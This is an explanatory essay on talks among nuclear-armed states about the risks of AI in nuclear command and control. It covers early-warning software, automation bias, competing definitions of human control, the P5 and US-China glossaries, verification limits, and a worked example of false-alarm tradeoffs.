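# Dialogue among nuclear-armed states on the risks of artificial intelligence

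## What is being discussed, and who would have to take part?

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and several of them are adding artificial intelligence (AI) to military systems that could affect whether those weapons are used. Dialogue among nuclear-armed states on AI risk consists of recent talks, some between governments and some between experts from these countries, on how to keep AI from helping to cause a nuclear war. The main result so far is that a number of states accept, in general terms, the principle that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Those states have not yet agreed on what the principle covers.

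The danger under discussion might begin when a satellite detects a burst of heat that may be a missile launch. Software compares the signal with past launches, combines it with radar tracks and intelligence reports, and shows an assessment to the officers on duty, who brief the head of state. The leader has a few minutes to respond and may not know that software selected the evidence at the top of the page. The rival government cannot tell what software is in use or what data went into it, so it cannot judge which of its own routine acts, such as a missile test or bombers leaving their bases, the software would rate as an attack.

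### The five steps of a nuclear decision

Each nuclear-armed state has some form of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3): the people, sensors, computers and links it uses to detect an attack, make decisions and send orders to its nuclear forces. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) draws on US doctrine to distinguish the authority to use nuclear weapons from the machinery that serves it. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, lists five functions that the authority involves: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces. Force management is continuous. The rest can be arranged as five steps, in the order a warning would travel: detection, assessment, options, authorisation and transmission.

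Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine, and radars track the missile. In the United States, this detection step is already semi-automated, and human operators interpret the results, according to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026). In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software, which learns patterns from data, to reduce false missile tracks for the US Space Force. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether the object is likely to be a missile.

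At the assessment step, people decide whether the launch is real and whether it is an attack on them. Agahi accepts that AI may be good at detecting a launch, but doubts that it has the political and military context to tell what the launch means. Warning systems went wrong long before modern AI. In 1983 Oko, the Soviet Union's partly automated system, reported incoming American missiles that did not exist, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false.

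Officers then lay out options, doing much of this work in peacetime. US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, and the other combatant commands nominate, vet and select targets before a crisis, according to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. AI could be used here to sort plans or predict how a rival will respond. Shanahan considers large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that informs nuclear decisions. He wants officials to disclose any use of them in work that supports nuclear options.

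Very few people can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. In the United States, the president has this authority. In India, only the political council of the Nuclear Command Authority has it, and a separate executive council advises the political council.

Transmission carries the order to the crews of missiles, submarines and bombers over links that have to survive an attack. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, points to Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand", as an earlier example of automation at this stage. The system was meant to send a launch order even if a first strike had killed the leadership.

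How long the chain takes depends on geography and posture. A state with a launch-on-warning posture plans to be able to fire before the incoming warheads land, which leaves it minutes. Shanahan notes that leaders in other crises could have days or weeks. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistani targets, including the Nur Khan air base, near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. Su and colleagues cite an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, who said that the country had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether an incoming BrahMos carried a nuclear warhead. A head of state can't deliberate in that time, so if Pakistan wants an answer that fast, sensors and software will have to supply most of it, whatever rule governs the final order.

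### How much AI is already in use

Outsiders know less about this than the volume of writing suggests. The plainest official statement came in March 2026, when the head of US Strategic Command said that AI and machine learning were "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" and that they help it analyse and interpret vast data streams (quoted in Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, 2026). A year earlier the previous commander, General Anthony Cotton, had told the Senate that the command would use AI to speed up decision-making while keeping AI subordinate to human authority.

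The sentence uses the word "integral" but names no system, and a headquarters that used AI only to sort intelligence reports could truthfully say the same. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who have written on nuclear AI since 2024, gave War on the Rocks (2026) a more restrained account. In their view, the use of AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which gives more priority to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, although some effort goes into the cybersecurity of NC3. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures, but he thought indirect use, in adjacent systems, almost certain.

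These accounts are compatible if the AI is mostly in systems around NC3 and seldom in NC3 itself. But it is hard to say where NC3 ends. By Shanahan's count, the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and far more ordinary sensors and networks feed into them or could do so. Whether a state "uses AI in NC3" therefore depends partly on how NC3 is defined, and governments need not define it the same way.

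Much of the remaining American evidence concerns intentions. Agahi reports that the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, has announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts miss. Space Systems Command, the Space Force's acquisition arm, states that missile tracking and interceptors "must be integrated with Artificial Intelligence", but this is a requirement for future equipment and concerns missile defence, not the command of nuclear weapons. Contractors' claims need even more caution. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes a forecasting product from Rhombus Power, a firm with a $200 million US Air Force contract, that made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 (78 per cent) came true. Accuracy on thousands of everyday forecasts is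 a poor guide to how well the same software would predict a nuclear launch, because it would have almost no examples to learn from.

There is less evidence about other countries, and much of it comes from their rivals. Su and colleagues' account of China's growing network of warning radars and satellites relies largely on US Defense Department and US Air Force research. Their statement that the BrahMos missiles used in May 2025 had AI-based guidance and target recognition relies on a Pakistani think tank. They also write that nobody has yet directly linked AI to efforts to build launch-on-warning postures, though many nuclear-armed states have explored it for early warning. AI appears to be present in the intelligence and planning work around American nuclear forces, and developers appear to be preparing it for warning systems, but public evidence of it in any state's launch procedures is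 lacking.

### Three routes to danger

Experts fear a loss of strategic stability, which Su and colleagues define as a condition in which no state has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build up its nuclear force. This stability depends on the ability to retaliate. A state can wait and check a warning if it is sure its forces would survive a first strike, but if it doubts this, it may feel that it has to fire before it loses its weapons. AI can disturb this stability in three ways, which need different remedies.

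**AI inside NC3.** A warning system can report an attack that is not happening or miss one that is. AI might reduce both errors. Agahi describes proposals to compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and to use software to detect unusual readings from a broken sensor. Su and colleagues add that faster processing could give leaders more time. But there have been few nuclear crises, so developers have little real data on which to train or test a system for one. An enemy could also corrupt the training data, and even the designers may be unable to explain why a system reached its result. People also tend to trust a machine's output too much, especially under time pressure. This tendency, called automation bias, means that leaving the formal decision to a human is a weak safeguard if that person in practice accepts whatever the screen shows.

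Shanahan worries in particular that the errors may start outside NC3. For example, an image-recognition program in an ordinary intelligence unit could mislabel a convoy. An analyst builds the label into a report, another program summarises the report, and by the time the result reaches the president, nobody remembers that AI was involved. Governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches missiles on its own, though they have not formally committed to renouncing one. But Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that AI's military effects depend more on organisations' training, doctrine and routines than on what any one model can do. If that is right, a promise that covers only the launch decision would leave most of the problem unaddressed.

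**AI that threatens a rival's retaliatory forces.** Submarines and mobile missile launchers are the hardest nuclear forces to destroy because they are hard to find. Software that could pick them out of masses of satellite, sonar and radar data would take away that protection, even if no country used AI in its command system. A May 2024 report from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, warned that AI, quantum computing and better sensors threatened US missile submarines, and argued for missiles on road-mobile launchers as a reserve. In 2018, researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing wrote that China and Russia were increasingly worried about American technology for tracking mobile launchers.

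Nobody has shown publicly that an AI system can reliably find submerged submarines, and the ChinaTalk discussion treats transparent oceans as a future capability. But Shanahan stresses that the belief that a rival is close to this capability can still do harm. A government that expects its submarines to become detectable may build more missiles, spread them out, or adopt launch on warning. Launch on warning makes the government depend on the speed and accuracy of its warning system, which raises the stakes of a false alarm.

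**AI-enabled conventional and cyber weapons that hit nuclear systems.** In 2024 and 2025 Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, used AI-guided drones on a large scale, and some of them damaged Russian early-warning radars, early-warning aircraft and strategic bombers. Moscow can see the loss of a warning radar as preparation for a worse attack, whatever the attacker intended. American planners also have "left of launch" operations, which aim to disable an enemy's missiles before they fly, by sabotage, cyberattack or air strike. Citing contracts and commanders' statements, The New Republic argues that AI is being added to the systems that would find the targets.

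Computer intrusions are even harder to interpret. Experts from China and the United States have jointly noted that spying on a nuclear network, or attacking a system with both military and civilian uses, could undermine stability even if the intruder had no nuclear purpose. They also noted that a third party might carry out such an intrusion to provoke a war. Several governments have widened the circumstances in which they might use nuclear weapons. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review mentioned responding to "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". Russia's doctrine of November 2024 covers aggression by a non-nuclear state backed by a nuclear-armed state.

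A pledge of human control addresses the first of these dangers but does little about the other two. A submarine hunt or a drone strike on a radar will alarm a rival just as much when a person authorises every step.

### The nine states and the others

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five that had tested a nuclear device before 1967: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Diplomats call them the P5 because they are also the permanent members of the UN Security Council. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and could do so only by giving up their weapons. North Korea joined in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in 2003, but other parties dispute whether the withdrawal was valid. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, which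 would make it difficult to include in any meeting about how states command them.

So the treaty's own meetings, which normally follow a five-year cycle, leave out four of the nine nuclear-armed states, including both sides of the most recent fighting between two such states, in May 2025.

Dialogue among the nine nuclear-armed governments would not be enough. The third route involves states like Ukraine, and Su and colleagues expect that American allies such as Japan may seek cyber and electronic means of disrupting an enemy's NC3. Private companies write much of the software. Shanahan wants experts from technology firms and universities to support the studies he asks military leaders to begin, because the armed forces cannot trace every influence of AI on their decisions without help from the people who build it. Academics and civil society groups also matter because they can often meet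 when their governments will not.

### Kinds of talk, and the treaty that lapsed

Diplomats classify such meetings by who takes part. Track 1 talks are among officials who speak for their governments. In track 1.5 talks, officials join outside experts in a private capacity, so they can try out ideas without committing their governments. Track 2 talks include only non-officials. Shanahan recommends all three for AI and nuclear weapons.

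The dialogue usually aims at risk reduction, meaning steps that make nuclear use by accident, error or escalation less likely without necessarily cutting arsenals. Many of these steps are confidence-building measures, which are agreed practices, such as a hotline or advance notice of missile tests, that make states less likely to misread each other. Traditional arms control, which limits the weapons themselves, is in poor condition.

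New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026 and has no successor. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed delivery vehicles and provided for on-site inspections, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ*. The treaty did not cover warning software, but it gave the two governments regular, verified information about each other's forces and the habit of asking for it. Russia offered to keep to the warhead limits for another year, while the United States said it wanted a better agreement that included China. Six months after the treaty expired, a source told Kommersant that no dialogue between Russia and the United States was under way and that Moscow saw no point in further initiatives for the time being (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом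 хорошего*, 2026).

Perry World House doubts that anyone can recreate the Cold War's two-power model for three nuclear "peers", America, Russia and China. It sees more room for agreement on the overlap between AI and nuclear weapons than on much else in either field, partly because worry about AI has given governments a new reason to talk. This view is more a hope than a finding. The institute has begun a project to look for measures that China and America might both accept.

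By October 2026, the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, had called for urgent negotiations, and President Trump had said he was willing to discuss nuclear disarmament with Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping if the three met in China in November. Their governments had not agreed on who should take part. The United States insists on including China, while Peskov said Russia could not ignore the British and French arsenals. Neither demand would bring in India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea.

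## Why does a shared vocabulary matter?

A government that promises to keep humans in control of its nuclear weapons wants to reassure its rivals. The promise can reassure them only if they can identify what would break it, because a promise compatible with every system the government might build gives them no new information. To identify a breach, both sides need to use the same terms in the same way. They also need a way to detect breaches, but they can't look for one until they know what counts as one.

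Negotiators had the same problem with older weapons. New START's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads depended on a rule that counted each bomber as one warhead, however many nuclear weapons it could carry. Moscow and Washington both knew the rule, so neither could mistake a heavily loaded bomber for cheating. Pledges about AI have no such rules. Su and colleagues suggest that one government might take "human control" to mean that a machine waits for a person's approval, while another takes it to mean that a person can interrupt the machine.

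### Four phrases for the human role

Governments borrowed most of these words from the debate on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. States have discussed such weapons at the United Nations since 2014.

A human is *in the loop* if a machine cannot act until that person approves, and *on the loop* if the machine acts unless the person intervenes. A sailor who watches a naval gun fire at incoming missiles by itself, and can switch it off, is on the loop. The terms specify who has to act, but not what the person knows or how much time there is. An officer who must decide in eight seconds from one flashing symbol is as much in the loop as one who has an hour and a room full of advisers.

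*Meaningful human control* is an attempt to fill that gap. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), which American experts compiled for an unofficial dialogue with Chinese counterparts, gives the term three components. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the setting to be sure that the action is lawful. Proper design, testing and training ensure that their control works.

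The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. They can exercise that judgment before the weapon selects a target. For example, a commander does so by sending a homing missile into an area that holds only enemy tanks, even though nobody controls the missile when it picks a tank. Su and colleagues explain that supporters of this wording find "in the loop" misleading because it suggests that a human stays in contact with the weapon from launch to impact, which is nearly impossible in practice. American nuclear policy still uses "in the loop" and sets a higher bar for nuclear weapons than for conventional ones.

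Other governments have their own preferences. In UN documents of 2024, Russia called the notion of "meaningful" control inappropriate and objected to any discussion of the forms and degrees of human involvement. The United States largely avoided the word "control" and wrote instead about machines that help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. Britain said the human role would depend on the weapon, its surroundings and its use. France stressed a human chain of command and human responsibility. Pakistan proposed restrictions and an effective system of national oversight. These positions concerned conventional weapons, and a government may well take a different one on nuclear weapons.

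The Chinese counterpart to the Brookings list is *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), from the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its working group included researchers from the National University of Defense Technology and two retired senior colonels. The group writes that "meaningful human control" is a concept from scholars' papers, not an official military term. It understands the phrase to mean that people confirm what the system proposes at critical points, such as when it verifies a target and before it strikes, and do not rely exclusively on sensors or on the weapon's own judgment. It treats "controllability" as another name for human control and applies it to the whole life of a system, from research to use.

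None of the four phrases fits nuclear weapons well. The debate on autonomous weapons is largely about whether a machine should pick the target. In a nuclear crisis, military staff will probably have picked the targets long before, and the leader needs to know whether a reported attack is real. States in the UN debate also want operators to be able to interrupt or deactivate a weapon, but nobody can recall a ballistic missile.

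### What counts as NC3, and as AI

If China and the United States agreed to keep AI out of NC3, they could interpret the agreement differently. The American definition ranges from situational awareness to the management of forces, and Shanahan notes that it includes procedures as well as equipment. In China, according to Su and colleagues, the term refers mainly to the software and applications of technical systems for command and control. An American official would therefore expect the agreement to keep AI out of the processing of satellite warnings, while a Chinese official could add AI to that processing and believe he was complying. A Chinese reader could also misunderstand an American commander who says that AI supports NC3. The commander may mean a program that predicts when a spare part will fail, while the reader thinks he means the software that carries launch orders.

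This contrast may be overstated. Su and colleagues rely on one study, from a US Air Force research institute, for the Chinese meaning. The Tsinghua group itself defines a command and control system more broadly than software, as whatever ensures that commanders can direct and restrain troops, operations and weapons. But that definition applies to the armed forces in general and does not mention nuclear weapons.

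The word "AI" causes at least as much trouble, even among Americans. In September 2025, Shanahan reported no evidence of plans to put AI directly into NC3. That same month, Mishra and Reiner (2025) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that automation and AI had been integral to nuclear weapons systems for decades. Both statements can be true. Mishra and Reiner, of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, count older programs that follow fixed rules, including the missile-warning software that identifies a launch and passes it to a human for checking. Shanahan is mainly worried about newer systems that learn from data and can behave in ways nobody programmed.

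Herbert Lin (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that staff in nuclear headquarters almost certainly write reports with word processors that auto-complete words, which is a use of AI in nuclear command. A ban on AI in nuclear command, taken literally, would forbid this. No government would observe such a ban, so each would privately decide which uses it had actually given up.

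Even the name of a nuclear posture can mislead. American officials tend to call theirs "launch under attack", because they would want several independent sensors to confirm an attack before firing. Others often call it "launch on warning". Su and colleagues find "launch under attack" misleading, since the American missiles would leave before any enemy warhead had exploded.

### Two states, one pledge

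Imagine that State A and State B each sincerely pledge that a human will keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and neither cheats. State B resembles a case Lin describes, in which software does everything from processing sensor data to giving the leader a confident recommendation. The table applies the pledge to the five steps between a warning and a launch.

| Step | State A | State B | What the pledge requires |
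|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Software marks possible launches, and operators can inspect the satellite and radar data behind each mark | Software combines all the data and displays only what it rates as a threat | Nothing |
| Assessment | Officers compare independent sensors, consider the political situation and judge whether the attack is real | Software calculates the probability of an attack, and no officer reviews the figure | Nothing, unless "the decision" includes judging the warning |
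| Options | Staff write the plans in peacetime, and the leader sees several, including a plan to wait | Software ranks the plans and shows the leader the first | Nothing, unless "the decision" includes choosing what the leader sees |
| Authorisation | The leader consults advisers and decides | The leader accepts or rejects the recommendation | A human must give the order |
| Transmission | Officers check that the order is genuine, and crews launch the missiles | Software checks the order and launches the missiles | Nothing, if "the decision" ends with the order |

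Both states keep the pledge throughout. An accident in November 1979 shows how much the difference between them could matter. A training tape ended up in an operational American warning computer and set off a false alarm. A realistic training tape contains all the sensor data that a real attack would produce, so Lin thinks that an AI system combining the data would almost certainly have reported a real attack. To recognise the error, someone had to look beyond the data. Several officers in State A could do that, but in State B only the leader could, with a few minutes to do it and no information except what the software supplies. Automation bias makes the leader less likely to refuse.

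The result changes with the wording. State B has a human in the loop, since no missile can leave until the leader approves. Whether it allows an "appropriate" level of human judgment depends on what its own government thinks appropriate. But State B would probably fail the Brookings test of meaningful human control, because the leader lacks the independent information needed for an informed decision. It would also fail the Tsinghua group's test, because it relies exclusively on the machine to judge whether an attack is under way. The American and Chinese experts differ on whether the phrase has any official standing, but their definitions would rule out the same system. Neither group was writing specifically about nuclear weapons or speaking for its government, but this overlap gives negotiators more to work with than the word "control" alone.

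Real pledges leave the same gap. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025) quotes two of them. The British, French and American wording of 2022 covers all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, while the 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi covers only the decision itself. The 2022 wording seems to include State B's assessment and transmission steps, but it leaves each government to determine which actions are "critical". Lin finds it similarly unclear whether "the loop" includes the assessment of early warning or recommendations about targets.

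For this reason, neither imaginary state should be much reassured by the other's pledge. If State A assumes that State B works the same way it does, it may send bombers on patrol believing that experienced officers will recognise a routine flight, when State B's software may rate the flight as the start of an attack. If State B assumes that State A relies on software as it does, it will give State A no credit for its caution.

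### What earlier glossaries changed

Experts and officials have written glossaries for nuclear talks before. A committee of American and Chinese scientists compiled a glossary of about 1,000 nuclear security terms, which led to an official P5 glossary, according to the US National Academies. The five governments set up a working group in 2011, with China as coordinator, and published a first edition in 2015. They finished a second in 2021, after three meetings in Beijing and one in London.

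The 2022 edition of the P5 Working Group's *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* adds 60 terms in English, Chinese, French and Russian. Much of it is technical. The part on nuclear weapons defines a detonator, a mobile missile launcher and a re-entry vehicle, and there are chapters on nuclear material, reactor safety and inspections. The part on strategic policy has just three entries: de-targeting, declaratory policy (what a state announces about its nuclear forces) and positive security assurances (promises to help a non-nuclear state that suffers or is threatened with nuclear aggression). No chapter covers command and control or AI. According to the foreword, the glossary has no legal status and commits no country to any position.

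The five states could agree on what a detonator is because no state's policy depended on the definition. In *US-China Strategic Nuclear Terminology* (The Diplomat, 2016), the Chinese nuclear scholar Li Bin pointed out that one such glossary defined technical concepts precisely but omitted general terms that matter more to the differences between Chinese and American thinking. His main example was deterrence, which uses nuclear weapons to preserve the status quo, whereas compellence uses them to change it. If one side begins a conventional attack and the other answers with a nuclear threat, Li doubts that anyone could say in practice whether the threat was deterrence or compellence.

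Opinions of the P5 glossary differ. Des Browne, the former British defence secretary who first proposed that the five states meet to discuss their treaty obligations, credited them with agreeing common definitions but was disappointed by their slow progress on disarmament (European Leadership Network, 2020). International Policy Digest was harsher about the first edition, calling the glossary the "one area of little urgency" to states without nuclear weapons. There is no sign that any of the five changed a weapon or a procedure because of it. The glossary does show that the five can sustain a modest technical project for a decade, and that scientists' unofficial work can become an official text.

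The Brookings and Tsinghua experts chose another method. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains that each side wrote its own definitions, so that readers could compare them, instead of looking for shared ones that both could tolerate. At their ninth meeting, in Munich, the experts discussed a first batch of six terms, including autonomy and human-machine interaction. The teams published their first lists in 2024. At a meeting in February 2025, they proposed 20 more terms, on the risks of AI, and each side defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

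Comparing the two lists reveals differences that a joint text would have hidden. Under the American list, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if the operator can override it. The Chinese list quotes an official 2022 paper that would prohibit only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which have five basic characteristics: they are lethal, operate without any human intervention during the mission, cannot be stopped once activated, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human predictions. A weapon with an off switch can therefore be autonomous by the American definition but fall outside the Chinese prohibition. Both governments could support "limits on autonomous weapons" for a long time without noticing that they meant different weapons.

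Definitions differ even for strategic stability, the purpose of the talks. Su and colleagues' definition concerns nuclear weapons and includes the absence of any reason to build more of them. Brookings defines it as a temporary condition in which neither side has a rational incentive to start using military force of any kind, and leaves out arms build-ups. If better submarine-tracking software led a rival to build 200 extra missiles but gave nobody a reason to attack, strategic stability would have suffered under Su and colleagues' definition but not under the Brookings one.

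Experts told Mishra and Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology that people in the nuclear field needed to understand AI terminology better, and the two wrote their primer for a workshop in Washington in April 2025. Its glossary explains 13 terms, such as "AI agent" and "multi-agent system". The glossary could help an official ask a contractor whether a program follows fixed rules, so that the same data always produce the same answer, or has learnt its behaviour from examples. It would not help anyone compare two pledges. The primer quotes US Strategic Command's promise to keep a human "in the loop", but the glossary does not define that phrase or human control. The P5's official list has no chapter on AI. The unofficial lists all explain AI terms, and the Brookings and Tsinghua lists also define meaningful human control, but none applies its definitions to nuclear decisions.

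### The case for leaving words vague

Diplomats often choose vague words on purpose, and here they have good reasons. A precise definition of human control at the assessment step might oblige a government to reveal how its warning system works, which would show an enemy where to interfere with it. Nuclear forces also differ, so a state whose weapons are on hidden submarines can accept a slow procedure that would alarm a state whose missiles are in known silos. The British argument that the human role depends on context is therefore somewhat persuasive, and a single detailed rule might suit nobody.

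A demand for definitions can also become a reason not to talk. Su and colleagues report that Russia has called any discussion of frameworks for governing AI premature because states lack a common understanding. If other governments insist on settling the vocabulary first, they give a reluctant government an excuse to wait. Lin adds that "meaningful" and "appropriate" are useful even without firm definitions, because they direct attention to what the human is supposed to do. An imprecise sentence that two presidents can both endorse may allow talks that insisting on precision would have prevented.

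But vague wording does not always secure agreement. An early version of the US-led political declaration on military AI in 2023 included a very general sentence on human control of nuclear decisions, which defined no terms. The United States still removed it, because consultations with allies suggested that the subject needed "much more discussion", and officials from some non-nuclear states feared that it would seem to legitimise nuclear use by humans. By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration without that sentence. Vague wording helps more when governments want the same thing and differ on details than when they suspect that the wording will serve someone else's purpose.

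The parallel glossaries suggest a way around part of the dilemma. To judge a pledge, a rival needs to know what the government making it means by "human control", but doesn't need to adopt that meaning. Two governments could therefore sign a general sentence and separately exchange accounts of how each applies it to warning, planning and launch. These accounts could describe what people do at each step without identifying specific sensors or code. This requires less agreement than a common definition and would still have revealed the difference between State A and State B.

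### Agreed words and unchanged practice

The more serious objection is that governments could agree on every definition without changing their behavior. For example, the P5 glossary defines de-targeting as a measure by which, in peacetime, missile systems are not aimed at any state's territory. The definition is clear and all five states accept it, but satellites cannot detect which coordinates are in a missile's guidance computer, and a crew can quickly enter new ones.

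Software makes this problem worse. Lin points out that in traditional arms control a state could watch its rival build submarines and silos or test missiles. AI developers work indoors, and an inspector cannot tell what a computer does without seeing the code running on it, and a determined government could easily disguise that code. He concludes that an international agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be fundamentally unverifiable. Su and colleagues cite some experts who argue that, without benchmarks and a governance framework, present commitments to human control offer little more than an "illusion of safety".

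If Lin is right, better definitions cannot prove that a state is keeping its pledge. They could even do harm, if a carefully worded text persuaded a government to relax its guard against another state's unchanged system. Still, his argument applies more strongly to code than to the procedures people follow when using it. An army that requires two officers to check a warning against separate sensors has to write that rule down, train officers to follow it and practise it in exercises. Foreign intelligence services may learn something about each of these steps. The evidence would be patchy and fall far short of inspection, but it would make a promise about what officers must do easier to check than a promise about an algorithm.

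Definitions are also useful inside a government, where no rival has to verify anything. Lin thinks states can reduce the risks of their own AI by limiting how they use it, whatever other states do. To do that, a defence ministry has to turn "human control" into instructions. Engineers building a warning display need to know whether it must show officers the raw radar data, and the officers need to know whether they may overrule the software and how long they have to do so.

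## Do the parties see the same danger?

Even when governments agree on what the terms mean, each will limit its own software only if it thinks AI could seriously harm it. Any limit reduces some danger but means giving up something, such as faster warning or better targeting. Two governments can understand a proposed limit the same way and still disagree on whether that trade is worthwhile. The government that feels safer, or expects its AI to be better than its rival's, gains less from the limit and can refuse, wait or ask for something else in exchange. Because a joint limit needs both governments' consent, the talks can go only as far as the less worried one will accept.

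The Pentagon was the less worried party in 2021. Chris McGuire, who then worked at the White House, told ChinaTalk that he had suggested a promise not to use AI for nuclear decisions, and that Defense Department officials found the idea strange because they did not see why anyone would use AI that way. He recalls that a sentence on human control got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review almost because the department had "bigger fish to fry". The promise was easy to make because it ruled out something nobody was planning to do. McGuire would oppose a broader one. He calls the demand for no AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) "profoundly wrong" because he expects AI to help greatly in detecting attacks.

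A government that hopes to gain from a dangerous capability can be as reluctant to limit it as one that doesn't fear it. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes war games that Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran with military officers, officials and academics from around the world. Many players who had a way to break into their opponent's NC3 used it. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with such an advantage launched a nuclear attack. Officials who think like these players would be reluctant to sign a ban on such intrusions, at least while they believed their own side was better at them.

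### False alarms and missed attacks

Governments that fear mistakes by warning systems may fear opposite mistakes. One may fear a false alarm (a false positive), which can lead a state to start a nuclear war by accident, while another may fear a missed attack (a false negative), in which a state can lose its nuclear forces before it knows it is at war.

The best-known false alarm is the one Petrov dismissed on 26 September 1983. The Oko satellites reported one American missile launch and then several more, and he had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He did not report an attack. The usual explanation is that the satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as the heat of missile engines. Petrov said in later interviews that he would have expected a real first strike to involve far more than a handful of missiles. That expectation came from his own idea of how the Americans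 would begin a war, not from the satellite data.

Petrov was not the only safeguard, because his superiors would still have had to believe him if he had reported an attack. But Schwartz and Horowitz note that such a report could have led Soviet leaders to order retaliation at once, and they worry that the next officer in his position might trust the machine. People who take this case as their model want fewer false alarms, more time, and officers who are free to doubt what the screen shows.

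A missed attack is a greater worry for a state with a small force that an enemy might destroy by surprise. *Fear of false negatives*, Lora Saalman's 2018 article on AI and China's nuclear posture, is about this worry. Su and colleagues, whose study Saalman co-wrote, cite the article when they describe the fear of missing a fast, precise and stealthy strike, conventional or nuclear. They argue that this fear leads states to adopt AI more widely and quickly. China has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, so its deterrent depends on weapons surviving an attack or being launched on warning. Yang Chengjun, a retired senior colonel of China's missile force, wrote in 2020 that China could launch on warning and that its reaction time was "within a few minutes".

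The views of one retired officer and one foreign specialist are weak evidence of what China's leaders fear, and Chinese experts do not all worry about the same thing. Lu Chuanying, a Shanghai scholar of internet governance, has written that opaque AI in nuclear control systems would lead people to doubt the system's decisions in an emergency. His concern is closer to the lesson others draw from Petrov.

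A single government can also have both fears. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike, so that it would not miss an attack. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, officials fed the program selective data that tended to confirm what they already believed about American aggression. The biased results made Moscow more likely to see an attack that was not coming, and they contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during a NATO exercise, Able Archer.

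### One software update and two reactions

A calculation shows how the two fears can collide. All the figures are invented, because governments keep the real ones secret.

State D has a small force of missiles in silos, and its leaders fear a surprise attack by State C. D's warning software makes 100 assessments a day, or 3.65 million in a century. It wrongly reports an attack in one of every 100,000 assessments and has a 20 per cent chance of missing a real one. If C attacks once in that century, D can expect about 37 false alarms and at most one true alarm. Because attacks are so rare, about 98 per cent of alarms are false, even though the software is right 99.999 per cent of the time when there is no attack.

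D's engineers now make the software more sensitive, so it reports an attack on weaker evidence. The chance of missing a real attack falls to 2 per cent, but false alarms become ten times as frequent. In the last row of the table, D's officers and leaders are assumed to act on one false alarm in 1,000.

| Over a century | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Expected false alarms | about 37 | 365 |
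| Chance of missing the one real attack | 20% | 2% |
| Share of alarms that are real | about 2% | about 0.3% |
| Chance of at least one mistaken launch | about 4% | about 31% |

The update reassures D, which is now much less likely to lose its missiles without warning. But it alarms C, because D's officers will receive ten times as many reports that C is attacking, and if they believed one, D's missiles would hit C.

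A mistaken launch would also be a disaster for D, since C would retaliate. D might still accept the update because the two governments would use different numbers in the calculation. C's leaders know they are not planning an attack, so for them every alarm is false and the second row of the table is irrelevant. D's leaders cannot know this, and they may also trust their own officers more than C does. If those officers would act on only one false alarm in 100,000, the chance of a mistaken launch after the update is about 0.4 per cent, not 31 per cent. Both governments could accept all the software's measured error rates and still disagree, because testing the software cannot establish C's intentions or how D's officers will behave during an actual alert.

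If C then proposes a limit on how sensitive warning software may be, D's leaders will think C is asking them to accept a one-in-five chance of losing their missiles without warning. Evidence that C could not carry out a surprise attack might change their minds, but more evidence about false alarms will not.

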